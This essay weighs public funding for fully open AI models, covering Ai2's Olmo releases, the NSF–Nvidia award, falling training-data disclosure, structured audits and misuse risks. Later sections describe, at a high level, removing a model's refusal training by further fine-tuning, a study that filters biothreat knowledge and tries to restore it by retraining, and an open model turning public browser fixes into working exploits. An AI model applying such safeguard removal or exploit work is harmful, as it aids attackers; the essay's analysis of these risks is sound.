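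Google's run is good evidence that the published recipe works, although it started from Ai2's initial weights and Ai2's team are co-authors. A short separate run from different random weights followed nearly the same path for the first 3.5% of training. Google's run doesn't yet include the long-document stage or the tuning, where Goodfire found the safety problem. No outside group appears to have repeated the 32-billion-parameter run, or independently taken any Olmo model from raw data to finished chatbot.

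The Google team also ran into a problem that shows why published reference results are useful. At one point its model seemed to be beating Ai2's, but tests on held-back data revealed that the model had been memorising because of a bug in the program that supplied the training text.

Checkpoints save the most money when outsiders repeat only part of a training run. At Ai2's speed, training the 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the second stage takes about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000. The same run costs about $7,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. If the developer has released the checkpoint from just before that stage, a university group could swap one dataset and measure the effect within an ordinary research budget. The whole main stage of the smallest Olmicro model takes only about a day on one eight-processor machine.

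### How far data disclosure has fallen

Few developers release enough for outsiders to make these checks. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 79.3% of downloads in 2022 went to models whose training data was both named and publicly available. By 2025 that share had fallen to 39% (39.8% in the study's detailed results). Hugging Face reported this fall to the Energy Department, but presented it as a share of models rather than downloads.

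The study covers 851,000 models, but annotators checked data disclosure only for the 2,875 that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week. These account for about half of all downloads. The standard was fairly strict, since a developer who described the data in detail but kept it private didn't meet it. The share of downloads going to models with no information about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

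One labelling rule makes the trend harder to interpret. For adapted models, the annotators looked only at the data used for the adaptation. They therefore labelled a compressed copy of a fully open model "not disclosed" if its uploader didn't mention data, but labelled a Llama model retuned on a public dataset "disclosed", even though Meta keeps Llama's original data private. Compressed versions rose from nothing to 12.2% of downloads over the period, so part of the fall probably reflects a change in what people download, not in how developers behave.

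Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Objections to releasing everything

Copyright and privacy are the most practical obstacles to releasing training data. A dataset of web pages contains other people's writing and personal details, and publishing it makes both easier to find and copy. If someone asks for their details to be removed, the host can delete them from its own copy but not from copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face acknowledges this difficulty and points to BigScience's restricted corpus and to StarCoder, a programming model whose developers built tools for removing personal data. Openly licensed collections such as the Common Pile avoid much of the copyright problem but contain less text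 to train on.

A developer could also keep the dataset on its own machines and let anyone search it. Authors could then find out whether their books were in it, though outsiders couldn't retrain the model. Where the law is unsettled, this compromise is probably better than secrecy.

California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that this won't bring accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind the data stay hidden. A list of websites, for example, doesn't show why a developer filtered out some pages and repeated others. Ai2's published filtering code and papers address part of this objection, so it applies more to summaries than to full release.

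Others would use structured access, which gives selected auditors deep access to a model under contract without releasing it to the public. Auditors can then examine the most capable closed models, which their owners aren't going to publish, without the weights being handed to people who would misuse them. Hugging Face favours one version, gated access, and particularly wants it to reach outsiders with no ties to the developer. Biderman was warier, objecting to a world where only the developers and "company-approved outside audits" can examine AI systems.

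Her worry is reasonable when the company chooses the auditor and can veto publication. A regulator could deal with that by choosing the auditors and requiring the company to preserve the exact version they tested, so a second team could repeat the work. Such an audit would help more than another open model would in judging whether a particular closed model is safe to sell. Audits are less suited to open-ended research because someone has to approve each project in advance, and few committees would have approved the search that ended at the fish pond.

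Outsiders can check some results without access to the model. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, anyone can run the checker to confirm every step, even if the developer has kept the model secret or deleted it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't need the model for that either. Similarly, they can run a thorough set of tests on a computer program, or compare a predicted protein shape with laboratory measurements.

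This is a strong objection to the broad claim that science done with closed models can't be trusted, but it doesn't help with claims about the models themselves. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the model produced it without training on a similar one. There is also no checker for whether a model treats job applicants fairly or has memorised someone's medical records.

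## Would publicly funded open models spread power, and what are the risks?

The three groups argue that the high cost of training concentrates power. Only a few companies can afford the computers and data needed to train a leading model, and those companies then decide who may use it, for what research and for how long. If governments paid for models and datasets that anyone could keep, universities and small firms could build on them without needing permission.

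In her 2023 statement, Biderman said that US funding was going overwhelmingly to a few rich companies that had made "the financial decision to stop sharing their research". She gave the example of Baldur, a formal reasoning model that several academics built with Google on top of Minerva. Google never released Baldur, and the academics lost access to it when the project ended. NSF also said, when it announced its award to Ai2 in 2025, that university laboratories could no longer afford to build or study powerful models.

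Hugging Face puts more weight on data. In 2024 it told NTIA that data would probably be the next point of monopoly as training got cheaper. It meant licensed text, records of how people use AI services, and the files that business customers upload. A year later it told OSTP that good data already cost nearly as much as the computing for a leading model, or more.

Public money could help supply training text, for instance by digitising library collections that anyone may then train on. It can't easily buy records of how people use models, which companies collect from their many users, and a public model that few people use won't generate many of these records.

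The last step of the argument is the least certain. A free model makes people independent only if it is good enough to be worth using and its makers don't rely on the same few companies.

### What the $152 million award has produced

The joint award from NSF and Nvidia to Ai2 is the best available test. It funds Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build models that handle images and other data as well as text. NSF's *Research Infrastructure*, the public record of the award, lists a five-year term, from August 2025 to July 2030. NSF's $75 million and Nvidia's $77 million come to about $30 million a year. By November 2025, NSF had formally committed only $18.1 million of its share, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards.

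Nvidia's contribution includes its own HGX B300 machines and business software, according to Wells in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*. A seller may overvalue its own goods, so the $77 million is hard to compare with NSF's dollars.

NSF announced a "fully open suite" of models for American scientists, but the award's public abstract is looser. It promises "open models" and open-source interfaces, eventually as a free or cheap service to researchers, but doesn't specify which parts Ai2 must publish, or when. Ai2 was more definite, saying it releases everything people need to analyse and retune its models or train them from scratch, and its record makes that believable. Another recipient could release much less and still match the abstract's wording.

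Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists eight releases, including Olmo 3, a coding agent called SERA, and Molmo 2, a model for images and video. According to Ai2, Molmo 2 came with nine new datasets, and its 8-billion-weight version beats the original 72-billion-weight Molmo on key benchmarks. It is unclear how much the award contributed to these releases. All eight came out before Ai2's new cluster came online in May 2026, and the page dates one of them to July 2025, before the award began.

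Since then Ai2 has released Olmo-core 3, a system for training models with up to about a trillion weights. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. Ai2 next released the Olmicro models, and then a research agent with 4 billion weights, described in its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. Ai2 did not credit Olmicro to OMAI when it announced that week's releases. No Olmo larger than the 32-billion-weight version had appeared by early December 2026, so the main benefit of the cluster is still to come.

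These sums are far smaller than a leading company's. OpenAI's Stargate project plans to invest $500 billion in American AI computing over four years, according to *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*, the company's submission to OSTP (Park, 2025). That averages $125 billion a year, about 4,000 times OMAI's annual $30 million.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, because much of Stargate's capacity will presumably serve paying customers. Even so, OMAI can't compete with the best-funded developers. It can pay for work on the scale of Olmo 3 32B, which cost $2.75 million to train. The full award would cover about 55 such runs if none of it went to salaries.

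Salaries are a problem too. Microsoft's hires from Ai2 included Hajishirzi, one of OMAI's lead researchers, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo. People familiar with Ai2's funding told GeekWire that its main backer was moving from yearly support to funding individual proposals, and would probably favour applications over new open models. The backer's spokesperson said it was still developing its strategies. If those people are right, Olmo will depend more heavily on the NSF award.

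Other fully open projects have found other patrons. In September, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. By the formula used above for Olmo 3, its training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as Olmo 3 32B. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing. Two of the main American efforts to make AI less dependent on a few companies therefore rely on Nvidia or its founder's family.

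Switzerland comes closer to what the three groups want. Mozilla describes a public consortium there that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

### How far fully open models trail

Fully open models are much weaker than open-weight models, so figures for open-weight models understate how far fully open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

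Scores on graduate-level science questions give a rough comparison of fully open and closed models. In December 2025, Park reported that GPT-5.2 scored over 93% on a "rigorous PhD-level science test", apparently GPQA. Olmo 3.1 32B, which Ai2 released that month, scored 57.5%. Anthropic had reported about 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so on this test the fully open model was about 18 months behind.

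The developers may have used different subsets of the questions, and Olmo does better at competition mathematics. But closed models have improved a lot in the year since, and Ai2 hasn't released a larger Olmo. The gap on this test is probably more than two years now, unless Marin's new model or another one has narrowed it.

Hugging Face has been too optimistic on this subject. In March 2025 it told OSTP that OLMo 2 matched the performance of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. But OLMo 2 32B scored 0.9 on the AIME contest, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

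A small firm that doesn't want to depend on OpenAI can already download Kimi, an open-weight model that is far stronger than any of Ai2's fully open Olmo models, and nobody can take that copy back. Public money would add the data and code, plus some protection in case companies stop releasing weights. That is a good reason to fund fully open models for research, but a much weaker reason to expect them to loosen any company's hold on the market for AI products.

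### Who profits from free models

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker doubt that openness does much to reduce the concentration of power. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they argued that large companies control the computing power, and much of the software, that people need to build and use open models. A start-up can download Olmo for free, but it will probably rent the processors from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Those companies can also copy Ai2's published methods into closed products without contributing anything in return.

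OMAI fits this description rather well. Nvidia sells more chips when more people train and run models, whoever owns them. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, told Wells that "we can't build the models without compute", which is why Nvidia matters so much to the project. Nvidia also makes its own Nemotron models and releases much, but not all, of their training data (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

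Outsiders still gain something from open models, because a laboratory that runs Olmo on a rented machine can move it to a cheaper cloud, which it can't do with ChatGPT. Hugging Face adds that programmers have adapted open models to run on single graphics cards and even ordinary processors, so some users need no cloud at all. Google has also retrained Olmo 3 7B on its own chips, which suggests that Ai2's recipe doesn't tie people to Nvidia. But Widder, West and Whittaker might have predicted that a group at Google would be the one to do this. Public computing time answers their objection better than a public model does, because users then don't have to rent from the same companies.

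Foreign rivals can use the results too, because Ai2 can't publish a model for American scientists and withhold it from Chinese ones. The weights would currently be of little use to China's leading developers, whose own open-weight models are well ahead of Ai2's, but the data and recipes might help newcomers anywhere. The White House seems to accept this risk. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in NSF's announcement that he wanted American open models to set the global standard, which they can do only if foreigners use them. The risk would become more serious if a public project ever produced the leading model.

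### Buying access to closed models instead

Many scientists don't want to study AI and just want the best tool. In OpenAI's December 2025 submission, Park asked for a National Frontier AI Access Allocation, which would give researchers at universities, national laboratories and non-profits enough use of advanced models for long projects. He compared it to telescope time. He also supported NAIRR and the release of federal data, and didn't argue against funding open models. His proposal competes with the three groups for the same budget more than it contradicts them.

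The gap in quality is the best argument for it. Park reported that GPT-5 helped design a cloning method that made a laboratory process 79 times more efficient. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it would be one of the sellers. Still, a biologist who can get help like that won't give it up for a model two years behind.

If NSF spent its share of OMAI, $15 million a year, on access to companies' models, 10,000 researchers would each get $1,500 of access a year, and the access would end when the funding did. The same sum spent on an open model produces something anyone can keep, although it becomes outdated quickly. Buying access also sends public funds to the companies whose influence the groups want to reduce. An agency could lessen these drawbacks by requiring vendors to keep old versions available and letting researchers spend their allocation on open-weight models too.

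A chemist screening new materials would probably do better with the allocation. But someone studying how training data shapes a model's answers would get almost nothing from it, because the company would still keep the data private.

### Misuse of weights that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban an account or correct a fault for everyone at once, but nobody can do this with weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so anyone with the weights can undo much of that by training the model a little further on examples of compliance. This takes very little computation compared with the original training.

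The groups reply that the marginal risk is small. In 2024 Hugging Face told NTIA that hostile states would rather build their own systems, and that people could often trick closed models into helping them. But it also said that open weights would be more dangerous than a closed service only if the attacker needed to retune the model in a way the service doesn't allow, the service could spot malicious output automatically, and its safeguards could withstand simple tricks.

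Under the last condition, an open model adds more to the risk as companies get better at protecting closed models, even if the open model hasn't changed. So a judgement made in 2024, when closed safeguards were easy to evade, may not hold two years later. Comparing each release with what is already out can also let every developer call its own small increase in risk marginal while the total keeps rising.

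Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Biderman, tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study involving EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. To remove knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, they searched the text for suspicious terms, then used a small model to select which of the flagged documents to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, some with filtered text and some without. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

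On test questions about this kind of biology, the filtered models did little better than guessing, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards that developers add at the end of training.

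That is an impressive result for such a cheap method, but the attack was also cheap. At the speed and price of the Olmo 3 run, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens costs less than $20. A determined attacker could spend far more, and would probably find collecting the text harder than paying for the processors. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Full openness adds another risk, because publishing the rejected documents would give attackers the missing text.

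Filtering suits some subjects better than others. Removing a few virology papers from the training data won't matter to most users, but removing everything about security flaws will make a model worse at programming. *Deep Ignorance* didn't cover hacking, where the evidence has changed a good deal since 2024.

### Does the argument of 2024 still hold?

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

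The resold access supports Hugging Face's old point that criminals can misuse closed models too. The cheap open models are harder to reconcile with its case for openness. In October the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

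It still makes sense to compare a release with the alternatives, but in hacking it is no longer safe to assume that a release adds almost no risk. Someone with GLM-5.3 doesn't need a stolen account, and no company can cut them off. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models. During those months, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws.

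The language models publicly funded so far add very little to this danger. Olmo 3 is much weaker than GLM-5.3, so a hacker has no reason to choose it. That will stay true until a publicly funded model surpasses the best models people can already download, which is unlikely on OMAI's budget.

A public laboratory could build a specialised scientific model, for example in biology, that is ahead of anything available for download, even while its chatbot is two years behind. Hugging Face itself noted in 2024 that narrow systems are easier to tailor to a particular threat, and NSF lists predicting protein function among OMAI's first applications. A funder that tested only the chatbot before release would miss the risk from the specialised model.
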